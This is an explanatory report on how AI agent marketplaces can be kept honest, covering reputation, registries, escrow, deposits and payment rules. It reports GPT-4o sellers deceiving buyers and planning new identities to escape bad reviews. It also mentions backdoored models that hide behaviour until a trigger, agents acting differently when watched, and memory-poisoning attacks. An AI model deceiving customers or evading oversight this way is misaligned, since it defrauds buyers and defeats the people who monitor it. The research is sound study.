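Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks who each applicant is and certifies only one pseudonym per person in each market. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other participants then know that the holder cannot return with a second certified name, though they do not know who the holder is. They can treat certified newcomers well and distrust everybody else. For AI agents, such a certificate would have to limit how many names each operator can have, because an operator can copy an agent any number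 of times.

### Why a better name can be a bigger temptation

Swanson got lower prices when selling from new accounts. A seller who takes payment and never sends the cards gains at most $15, then loses about $1.20 per sale under a new name, so the losses exceed the gain after about a dozen sales. In the experiment, the discount showed no sign of shrinking even after some of the new accounts had received more than ten positive ratings, so cheating on one lot looks unprofitable. But a popular seller may hold payments for fifty lots at once and can keep all of them before the first complaint appears.

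*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents whose names cannot be traced to an accountable person or company. The model describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, is the agent's average customer rating. The maturity, *M*, is how much recent activity that rating is based on.

The agent's rating and record together determine *v*, the volume of business customers give the agent in one period. In the paper's numerical examples, *v* is the square root of their product, *F* × *M*, measured as a share of the maximum. An agent with a rating of 0.9 attracts 30% of the maximum volume if its record is a thin 0.1, and 90% if its record is 0.9.

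In each period, the agent either works honestly and chooses how much effort to put in, or takes as much of its customers' money as it can. In practice, the operator may make this choice. The other terms appear below with invented values for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 10% |
| *θ* | Share of volume that a cheat can take | 60% |
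| κR | Fixed cost of re-entering the market after cheating | $1,000 |
| κS | Stake that a cheat forfeits, as a share of volume | None at first |
| *a* | Income lost per period on each dollar locked up as a stake | 5% |

A cheat takes *θv*, forfeits the stake of κS × *v* and pays κR to re-enter. An honest agent earns *fv* but loses *a* × κS × *v* because it cannot use the staked money elsewhere. Subtracting the honest payoff from the cheat's gives the condition under which cheating pays more within one period:

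[*θ* − *f* − κS(1 − *a*)] × *v* − κR > 0.

At a volume of $10,000 with no stake, the cheat takes $6,000, pays $1,000 to re-enter and gives up a $1,000 fee, gaining $4,000 compared with honest work. At a volume of $1,500, the cheat takes $900, pays $1,000 to re-enter and gives up a $150 fee, losing $250. Cheating and honest work pay the same at a volume of $2,000. A better name makes cheating more tempting because it brings in more business, which increases the amount the cheat can take while the cost of re-entry stays the same.

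A stake of about 42% of volume removes the gain from cheating when volume is $10,000. The agent locks up about $4,211 and ends the period with $789 whether it cheats or works honestly. The calculation leaves out the cost of doing the work, which a cheating agent avoids, so the stake would have to be somewhat larger.

### Counting the business that a cheat gives up

The one-period condition leaves out future income, the main reason to protect a good name. Gatta and colleagues account for it with a discount factor *β*, the value today of a dollar earned next period. An agent that keeps the same volume and works honestly forever earns *fv* every period, a stream worth *fv*/(1 − *β*) today.

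In the illustration, with *β* = 0.95, honest work at a volume of $10,000 is worth $20,000. Cheating yields $5,000 after the re-entry cost, plus whatever the new name earns. If the new name attracts almost no business, honesty is far more profitable. With *β* = 0.75, honest work is worth only $4,000, and cheating pays at any volume above $5,000. A low *β* could describe an agent with few customers, or one whose operator expects to close it soon.

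The paper derives a simple test for the case in which reputations change very slowly and there is no stake. A better reputation makes cheating more attractive if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), and honesty more attractive if *θ* is smaller. For the invented values with *β* = 0.95, *θ* is 0.6, well below *f*/(1 − *β*), which is 2, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive.

This result depends on how long a cheat needs to rebuild. Suppose again that *β* is 0.95, and that a new name earns nothing until it regains its full volume of $10,000. Cheating once gains about $480 overall if that takes four periods, but loses about $300 if it takes five. Buyers' distrust of newcomers lengthens the wait, which is how the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model keep established players honest.

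A cheat might also keep the old name. Suppose an agent has a level and a maturity of 0.9, and each period's feedback moves the level a tenth of the way towards the newest rating. One period of theft, rated zero, lowers the level to 0.81 and the volume by only about 5%. Starting again under a new name, with both numbers at 0.01, would cut the volume to 1% of the maximum. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations if the market forces a cheat to start again than if part of the old record survives. A marketplace that averages a theft into thousands of good ratings barely punishes it, although the eBay sellers' falling sales suggest that human buyers can react more sharply than the change in the average would imply.

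The model assumes that cheating always damages the agent's standing and that ratings are genuine. But a theft that customers fail to notice would not damage the agent's standing, and an operator with many false identities could give its own agent good ratings. The paper also has no data on actual agents, so it can show the conditions under which reputation would fail but not how often they occur in real markets.

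### What stakes cost honest agents

Future business can greatly reduce the stake a market needs. The paper's baseline values are a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and a re-entry cost equal to 5% of the maximum volume. With *a* at 3%, the one-period condition requires a stake of about 61% to remove the gain from cheating at every volume. When future income is included with *β* = 0.9, the formula for slowly changing reputations implies that unstaked agents cheat once their volume passes about 45% of the maximum. A stake of roughly 8% is enough to stop them. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that the formula was accurate for slow-moving reputations but less accurate as reputations changed faster.

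If *a* exceeds 1 − *β*, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to a busy agent, because locking up money is so costly that it substantially reduces honest income every period. Within the paper's limits, which require the fee to exceed the cost of the stake, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change slowly. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee, but they suspect that such a stake could cause more cheating.

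Stakes also affect the quality of honest agents' work. In the illustration, the 42% stake costs an honest agent $211 per period, about a fifth of its fee. This makes each extra customer worth less, so the agent has less reason to earn better ratings through careful work. The paper proves that a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and can reduce it. Effort also tends to fall as the rating rises, because further improvement brings in less new business. It tends to rise as the record matures, because customers give more weight to a rating with a long history.

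Every agent in the model is willing to steal if stealing is profitable. An agent made reliably honest by training would gain nothing from the deterrent but would bear the same cost as the others, unless the market could identify it as honest and exempt it. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Markets can also lower the cost of the stake by paying interest on it or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

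## Whether an AI agent can carry a reputation

Suppose a firm hires a purchasing agent that has averaged 4.9 stars over 2,000 orders. The next day, the agent's operator switches to a cheaper model and adds an instruction to favour sellers who pay commission. The agent keeps its name and its 4.9 stars, although customers gave those ratings when it ran on a different model and without that instruction.

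Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is unworkable for AI agents because ratings attach to what they call a container, such as a registered name or a digital wallet, while conduct depends on the configuration inside it: the model, instructions, tools and memory. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in which distinct personality states share one body. Courts have struggled for over a century to decide whether one such state should be held responsible for what another did.

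### Eight conditions for a working reputation

The argument rests on four features of agents. An operator can replace an agent's parts separately. The agent's character is easy to change. In a 2023 experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona to a language model made its output up to six times as toxic. The agent's memory is detachable, because using a model does not alter its weights and the operator can erase any stored notes. Outsiders can also tamper with those notes, and one attack that used ordinary queries to plant false memories succeeded 98.2% of the time. Finally, copying an agent costs almost nothing.

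Hu and colleagues also draw on game theory, biology and economics to list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The table summarises why they think agents fail these conditions, then applies them to a company that operates agents under its own legal name.

| Condition | Why the agent falls short | The identified operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Its parts can change under one name | Holds while the company exists |
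| Consistent behaviour | New instructions or models change its conduct | Holds in part, since testing habits tend to last |
| Repeated dealings | A different configuration may do the next job | Holds unless the company plans to leave |
| Memory | It does not learn lastingly from experience | Holds |
| Observable conduct | It may behave differently when watched | Same difficulty |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Punishment leaves no lasting mark | Holds if it has money or future business to lose |
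| Costly identity | Copies and new names are nearly free | Holds only if new companies are hard to set up |
| Learning from others' punishment | Agents share no common experience | Holds |

Most of the failures disappear when the rating belongs to the operator. Even for the agent, some are less complete than Hu and colleagues suggest. They imagine telling an agent that it has been to a "virtual jail". The agent writes contrite text, then forgets the lesson when its context clears. But an operator can repeat the lesson before every job, and the toner experiment showed that agents can respond even to reading about someone else's punishment. The harder problem is that an operator who profits from cheating has no reason to tell the agent about the punishment.

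### When nobody stands behind the agent

Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services usually have an identifiable operator who can bear the consequences, but they expect this to become less common. As agents delegate to other agents, the person nominally in charge may take the blame for acts they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be nobody to blame, for instance when an abandoned agent keeps running. Some agents on blockchains already control their own digital wallets.

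How much this matters depends on how many agents will have no accountable operator and whether anyone has to deal with them. A marketplace can refuse them, much as a bank can refuse to open an anonymous account.

One objection is that companies have no bodies or feelings either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that the people behind a company can lose their wealth, jobs or liberty. This is a good reason not to attach the reputation to the agent, but it also supports rating the operator, which has such people behind it.

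Hu and colleagues also answer two technical objections. Better training may give models steadier characters, but operators could still swap an agent's parts. Models that keep learning after deployment might remember sanctions, but their behaviour would also change more often, which would make old ratings less useful. Hu and colleagues are more receptive to a legal proposal for companies run by AI and owned by people, because it would tie each agent's actions to a human owner.

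### Ratings of something that fears nothing

Reviews of a washing machine help buyers, even though the machine can't respond to them, because the next machine of the same model will be much like the last. Ratings of an AI agent can inform buyers in the same way. It even helps that agents are easy to copy, since thousands of identical copies can share one record.

Hu and colleagues recognise this informational role but think silent updates and drifting behaviour undermine it. Whether they do depends on how quickly ratings arrive compared with how often the agent changes. If 25 transactions were enough to judge an agent, as they usually were for sellers in the eBay model, an agent filling 500 orders a day would have an informative record in a little over an hour. Buyers would then need to know when the configuration last changed so they could ignore older ratings.

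Speed also helps cheats, because an agent can build a good record on small jobs within hours and then exploit it on one large job. Researchers have trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appears, and later safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A rating is therefore better evidence that an agent can handle routine work than that it will stay honest when a lot of money is at stake.

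Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance than rate them afterwards. They argue that agents should be watched, not trusted, and propose software that continuously compares an agent's actions with its declared purpose and stops it when it deviates. They would also cryptographically bind the agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation.

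That last measure would repair ratings more than replace them, because agents would still have reputations between resets. But it is hard to decide which changes should trigger a reset. No agent will keep a record for long if every new memory resets it, but if only a new model does, the operator in the opening example could still add its instruction about commissions and keep the agent's record. Hu and colleagues leave this question open and note that nobody has explored how the measures would work together.

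### A public register on the blockchain

Agent ratings are already in use on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that no single company controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard that would let agents from different organisations find and assess one another through three registries.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. In the reputation registry, clients post numerical scores with labels such as "quality" or "uptime", and can link to evidence such as a payment receipt. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it. The validation registry is meant for work that needs an independent check. For example, a validator might repeat the task and forfeit a deposit if it reports the result dishonestly.

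The first two registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that the validation registry was still being reworked in September and was not part of the official release. Singh also points out that an owner can sell an agent's token and that the ratings go with it. The buyer could then put a different agent behind a well-rated name, which is the problem Hu and colleagues describe.

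The designers acknowledged in a draft of the specification published by Ethereum that Sybil attacks, in which one party acts through many false identities, could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They expected other services to emerge that would judge which reviewers deserved trust.

### What the register contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the linked files and recorded what each entry cost to post.

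| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings posted | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

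Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description file at all.

The scores differed in scale and in what they measured. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. Several hundred entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue, so an agent's average score could combine dollar amounts with ratings.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts enormous positive or negative numbers. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker needs to post a single score of

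(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but averages would still be easy to raise because most agents have few ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 87.5 reaches 90 with one perfect score. Among ratings that appeared to use the 100-point scale, the median agent needed one perfect score to reach 90, which costs about a quarter of a cent to submit on Base.

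Few ratings came with any sign that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. One reviewer on the Base blockchain posted 1,181 ratings of a single agent.

Xiong and colleagues looked for false identities by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagging reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder does not prove common control, since an exchange may fund many unrelated customers from one wallet. But the largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of software than of real customers.

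Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by about 9. The study does not establish whether anybody lost money by relying on the scores. The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, but that is still 259 times the cost of changing its score. The incentive to cheat would grow if agents handled more business.

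### Capping the money a reputation can unlock

Xiong and colleagues recommend hiding inactive agents, giving each label a fixed scale and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean. They would also limit each reviewer's influence, group reviewers who share a funder, and tie each rating to a verifiable payment or task. A payment requirement alone would not stop an operator from buying from its own agent through a second wallet, since the operator would get the money back. The researchers therefore also want influencing a score to cost more when more value is at stake, for instance through a deposit that dishonest reviewers would forfeit.

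*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Participants extend trust to one another in fixed amounts of money. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along one or more chains from buyer to seller. The payment ties up that trust on every link until the buyer gives feedback. Praise frees the trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller equal to the payment. A complaint destroys the trust that the payment used.

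Suppose honest participants have extended $20 of trust in total to a fraudster's accounts. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts and have them praise one another, but any payment from an honest buyer must still pass through the links that carry the original $20 of trust. Honest buyers can therefore have no more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at any one time.

The limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which based payment limits on the total amount of praise, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Those rules had no defence against false identities, so the results do not show how AgentValve compares with other protections.

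Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation system can resist false identities if it treats all participants alike. AgentValve treats participants differently, because trust starts from a few that its designers chose. It also doesn't depend on agents fearing a bad rating, so it combines feedback with the kind of advance constraint that Hu and colleagues favour.

As a trade-off, the system refuses many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions. Even under the loosest limits they reported, only half of 100 sample payments went through, and 44 of the 100 could not have gone through under any limits because there was too little trust in the network. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded. New sellers can buy some initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, similar to the dues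 that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model.

The cap also limits only the money at risk at any one moment. Total losses can exceed it over time, because if a buyer does not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the trust and the fraudster can use it again.

### Knowing who runs the agent

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "Know Your Customer" rules. "Know Your Agent" schemes extend these checks to software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides the task into five checks, including which legal person stands behind the agent, what the agent has permission to do, and who can stop it or put things right. These schemes address the weakest point in the case for rating operators, which is that a dishonest operator may be impossible to find.

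Trulioo's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* describes one commercial version. Trulioo, an identity-checking company, first verifies the organisation responsible for an agent and screens it for money laundering. It then records the agent's purpose and permissions in a signed "passport", which Trulioo can revoke. Other businesses can check whether the agent still matches what Trulioo approved, which partly links the agent's name to its configuration. The service is in early testing, and Trulioo warns that verification does not guarantee future behaviour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes another design, which combines verified identity and payment details in one digital token so that an agent can sign up with an unfamiliar service and pay it in a single step.

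Live trials remain narrow. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes one between Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account and could request currency trades. Kinexys's agent checked the other agent's identity and signed mandate, then made the trade, refused it or passed it to a person. Visa and two payment-software companies are testing agents that pay invoices a buyer has already approved. In both trials the parties are known companies, so neither shows how such checks would work among strangers.

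Strict identity checks could exclude many honest participants. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, notes that just over three million organisations hold a Legal Entity Identifier, the closest thing to a global business ID, while one commercial database lists more than 625 million businesses. Requiring this identifier would exclude more than 99% of them. Schemes can accept other records, but a hobbyist who runs an agent without a company may still have none.

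Verification also creates records of who deals with whom. SecurityBrief UK's *Experian launches Agent Trust for AI-led commerce* (2026) describes a scheme in which the credit-reporting company Experian ties an agent's actions to a verified consumer and tracks the agent's behaviour in a registry. A public blockchain exposes more, because anyone can read its permanent record of who rated whom. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes credentials that would let participants prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are. Like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms, such credentials could limit false identities while protecting privacy. But a cheated customer would have nobody to sue unless someone could lift the anonymity.

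Some agents will not identify themselves. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services and businesses that an agent working through a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. He advises them to check any credentials an agent presents and, whoever appears to be asking, to limit risky actions with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result.

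## Escrow, deposits and warranties

A buyer can deal with an agent it cannot identify if somebody has set money aside before the deal. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A deposit, or stake, is money the seller forfeits if it cheats. In both cases the money is already set aside when the seller misbehaves, so nobody has to find the seller, sue it or keep track of its reputation. A warranty promises the buyer compensation, but it disciplines the seller only if the seller ends up paying.

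### An escrowed job, step by step

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrowed jobs on Ethereum, the blockchain that also hosts the agent registries. Suppose a shop's agent, the client, hires another agent, the provider, to translate a product catalogue for $500.

The client creates a job that names an evaluator and a deadline. Once the two sides agree on the price, the client pays $500 into a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds the money and releases it according to fixed rules. The client cannot then withdraw the money on its own, so the provider can start work without fear that the client will disappear. The provider finishes the translation and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. If the deadline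 passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

A provider whose work fails isn't paid for the time and computing power it spent. Suppose that careless work would save it $200 and that the evaluator always approves good work. Becker's condition applies again, with the withheld payment as the fine. Careful work pays better if the probability of rejecting careless work, multiplied by the $500 price, exceeds $200, so the evaluator has to catch more than 40% of careless jobs.

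Crapis and colleagues also recommend recording each outcome in the ERC-8004 reputation registry. Those ratings would come from funded jobs, unlike nearly all the ratings that Xiong and colleagues found there.

### Where escrow breaks down

How well the escrow works depends on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and the standard offers no appeal. The client may act as its own evaluator, so it can read the translation, reject it and take back the $500. If the evaluator does nothing, the client can get a refund after the deadline even if the provider has delivered the work. The sample code can give the evaluator an incentive to favour the provider, because it can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work.

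In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, contributors proposed that evaluators also post stakes and that software assign them to jobs partly at random, so that clients could not choose friendly ones. A minimum stake and a waiting period would make it expensive to create evaluators and discard them. But a person or program would still have to decide when an evaluator had judged wrongly, and could be biased too.

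Some parts of a job are hard for any evaluator to check, such as how a toner supplier treats its waste. If an evaluator misses most careless work, holding the payment in escrow does little to discourage carelessness.

Escrow also protects only the money it holds. One optional extension in the specification lets a client give an agent capital to exchange for another currency. Suppose the fee is $10 and the capital is $1,000. The contract holds the $10 but forwards the $1,000 to the provider as soon as the client funds the job. If the provider keeps the $1,000 and lets the deadline pass, the client gets back only the $10. Requiring a deposit of more than $1,000 would remove the incentive to do this, but it would also shut out honest agents that do not have that much to lock up and, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues, reduce what the others earn.

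### How a deposit separates honest sellers from cheats

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose to make high- or low-quality goods and could advertise either as high quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying.

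High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to the buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2, sold for $3 and were worth $4. In half the market conditions, a seller could also attach a "truth warrant" to a listing, backed by an $8 deposit for a claim of high quality. A buyer who received worse goods than advertised could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
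|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, deposit not forfeited | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, deposit forfeited | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of deceptive sales with deposits, a dishonest seller earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars per sale. When *p* exceeds one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns.

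That threshold compares one sale with another, but sellers also had a production budget of $18 per round, enough for nine low-quality units or four high-quality ones. Nine fakes earn more in total than four high-quality units unless buyers successfully challenge slightly more than half of the fakes. A deposit that looks large enough for a single sale may therefore be too small when cheating also lets a seller sell more.

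In theory, a deposit can deter cheating and also reveal who is honest. An honest seller expects to get the $8 deposit back, so offering it costs little, while a cheat expects to lose it. If buyers refuse to pay $8 for goods without a deposit, honest sellers will offer one and cheats will find no customers. This works even for a newcomer with no ratings. Without deposits, wary buyers would avoid all goods advertised as high quality, and only low-quality goods would sell. Each low-quality sale creates $2 of total benefit for the buyer and seller, compared with $8 for an honest high-quality sale.

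### What the GPT-4o sellers did

The table gives averages per run, over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Misrepresented sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%, and both sides gained. But the deposits may not have worked as the theory describes. The 14 deceptive sales earned $84, exactly $6 each, so the reported totals contain no forfeited deposits. Either the remaining cheats offered no deposits, buyers did not challenge their sales, or the totals exclude penalties.

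Dishonest sellers did not need to offer deposits, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale. A seller could misrepresent its goods without offering a deposit and still be sure of earning $6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller interested only in profit would do this. Bad ratings did not reduce sales either, so the experiment provides little evidence about how deposits compare with ratings in a market where buyers avoid sellers with poor records.

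The sellers did not know that everything would sell. Their instructions said that buyers had limited budgets, that better ratings might attract more buyers, and that a warrant signalled confidence in the product. GPT-4o may have chosen to be honest because it expected buyers to reward honesty. Its training may also have made it somewhat reluctant to deceive, which would help explain why most sales were honest even without deposits.

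The simulation also seems to have left out the cost of tying up capital. In the market with deposits, sellers spent an average of about $16.50 of their $18 budget on production each round. That left too little for even one $8 deposit, so any deposits they offered probably did not reduce what they could produce.

### Price wars and other pressures

In a second set of runs, the researchers posted one of three messages about business trouble in a channel where sellers could talk to one another. One message announced higher platform fees, one warned of competitors cutting prices, and one described a loan payment that the seller could not cover. The table shows misrepresented sales per run.

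| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits worked poorly in the price war because shrinking profit margins made honesty less attractive. But the platform set all prices, and the message did not change them, so honest sellers still earned $4 per high-quality sale. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8 for the two price-war averages, and five runs are too few to tell whether deposits failed there.

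These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 45.8 and 14.0, because sellers in the earlier runs could not talk to one another. Deception was also far more common in those runs, and it seems unlikely that a looming debt made sellers more honest in the later ones. Communication may have changed their behaviour, but the experiment did not test it separately from the bad news.

### Did deposits change how sellers reasoned?

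The researchers also interviewed sellers every round in markets with ratings only. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller said it would switch to low quality to maximise its final profit. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and they did so about 11 times per run. In 43% of answers, they favoured selling low-quality goods at the start, before buyers had any history to consult.

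These answers fit the weaknesses of ratings described by Cabral and Hortacsu and by Friedman and Resnick. But each question offered only two options, and some questions were leading. The question about new identities stated that the seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. The sellers' instructions also made profit their only objective. The interviews therefore show what GPT-4o will plan when told to maximise profit, not what it would do for an operator who also asked it to be honest.

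Lei and colleagues argue that deposits changed the sellers' reasoning as well as their actions. They used software to sort the sellers' written reasoning by topic. With ratings only, sellers wrote mostly about recovering from bad reviews, and deceptive plans became more common in the last three rounds. With deposits, they wrote more about product quality and truthful marketing, and that focus stayed steady to the end.

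The wording did change, but there are simpler explanations. Sellers in the second market had read instructions about truth warrants, misleading claims and penalties, so it is unsurprising that they used similar language. They also cheated less, so they had fewer bad reviews to write about. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right because the researchers did not conduct any in markets with deposits. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its choice.

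A better test would be to remove the deposits halfway through, tell the sellers, and see whether they start cheating again. Repeating the test with a newer model would also help, since GPT-4o was several generations old by late 2026.

### When people do the buying

Deposits have also worked when AI agents sold to people. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. AI sellers deceived buyers when only ratings restrained them, and deposits reduced the deception. According to Lei and colleagues, honest sellers also earned more.

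A companion paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment of the same size in more detail. Buyers saw seven products per round and could buy at most three, so sellers had to compete. Sellers could discard a name with a bad reputation for free. An honest seller made $4 without a deposit and $6 with one, because goods with deposits sold for $2 more. A dishonest seller made $8 without a deposit and $2 if it offered one and lost it.

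In a seven-round game, sellers who offered deposits made their first sale about three rounds sooner, which supports the idea that deposits help newcomers. The paper describes deposits as nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares a deposit with only one point of net positive ratings. A deposit was associated with about 0.31 more units sold, and each additional point with about 0.16, so two more satisfied customers would have helped a seller about as much as a deposit.

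In both the human and the all-AI experiments, a perfect judge decided every challenge. Real judges make mistakes, and in the companion paper's proposal the judges would be juries of users. Mistaken rulings would cost honest sellers their deposits, so fewer honest sellers might offer deposits.

### Who pays for a guarantee

Marketplaces can also compensate buyers without asking sellers for deposits. *Reputation and Regulations*, a 2016 study of eBay, estimated that adding buyer protection raised total welfare by 2.9%. Sellers' quality improved and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Buyers also paid a smaller premium to sellers with a reputation badge, presumably because buying from other sellers had become less risky.

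eBay did not simply absorb the losses. ChannelX (2009), a trade publication, reported that eBay UK would refund a buyer, send the seller a bill and possibly suspend the seller's account. The seller therefore had a reason to avoid claims, though eBay needed to be able to collect. The system could also be unfair to sellers. ChannelX described a buyer who still had the machine in question and had heard nothing about returning it.

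A guarantee can make matters worse if the marketplace pays for it instead of the seller. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (2013), Cai, Jin and colleagues studied Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace similar to eBay. From October 2001, Eachnet reimbursed cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan per purchase, enough to cover 98% of transactions in full. In September 2002, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100. Eachnet warned sellers who cheated and removed them after three warnings, but the warnings carried no fine.

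When Eachnet's buyer protection was more generous, sellers received fewer positive ratings and more warnings. Prices were higher, fewer listings ended in a sale, and the market had fewer sellers. Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, which makes the market more attractive to cheats. The evidence is correlational, so other changes at Eachnet may have contributed. Eachnet checked every trader's government identity card, which made it hard for cheats to return under a new name, but this was not enough to keep sellers honest while the marketplace covered buyers' losses.

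## Payment networks and who bears a wrong purchase

Buyers who pay by card have a guarantee that does not depend on the marketplace. A cardholder can dispute a payment, and the bank that issued the card may then reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The merchant usually loses the money. As at Eachnet, the effect on conduct depends on who bears the loss. When an AI agent makes the purchase, the loss often falls on someone other than the company whose software made the mistake.

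### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a traveller tells a shopping agent to book a flight to Denver on Friday for under $500, then goes to bed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is a set of technical rules for such purchases. It relies on mandates, signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

The agent first drafts two "open" mandates, so called because it has not chosen a flight yet. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy, and the payment mandate limits what it may pay. The traveller approves both on a trusted screen, which must run on fixed code, not a language model. Once the agent finds a ticket, the airline sends a signed offer, and the agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact offer. The airline checks the ticket against the traveller's limits, and the company that holds the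 card details checks the payment against them before it releases a payment credential. Fixed code must make these checks too, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker.

On a card network, the credential is typically a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only under set conditions. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, a Visa executive explains that under Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company loads the user's instruction, such as a $500 limit for an airline ticket, into its network. Visa then checks that the agent's request for a credential matches the user's instruction, and that the merchant's request for payment matches the agent's request. If both match, the payment can go to the card issuer for approval, and the airline issues the ticket.

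The traveller wakes up, finds a mistake and disputes the charge. The mandates and the receipts that each company signed can show what everyone saw and approved. But AP2 leaves others to decide how to use this evidence, how long to keep it and who should pay.

### What Visa's 2026 rules require

Card networks have long recognised two kinds of payment. In one, the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase. In the other, a merchant charges a stored card later, relying on an earlier payment that the cardholder authenticated. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, points out that an agent's overnight booking fits neither if the cardholder is asleep and has never dealt with the airline. Fraud software may also detect that the order comes from a data centre, with no typing or screen movement, and send a text-message passcode that the agent cannot receive.

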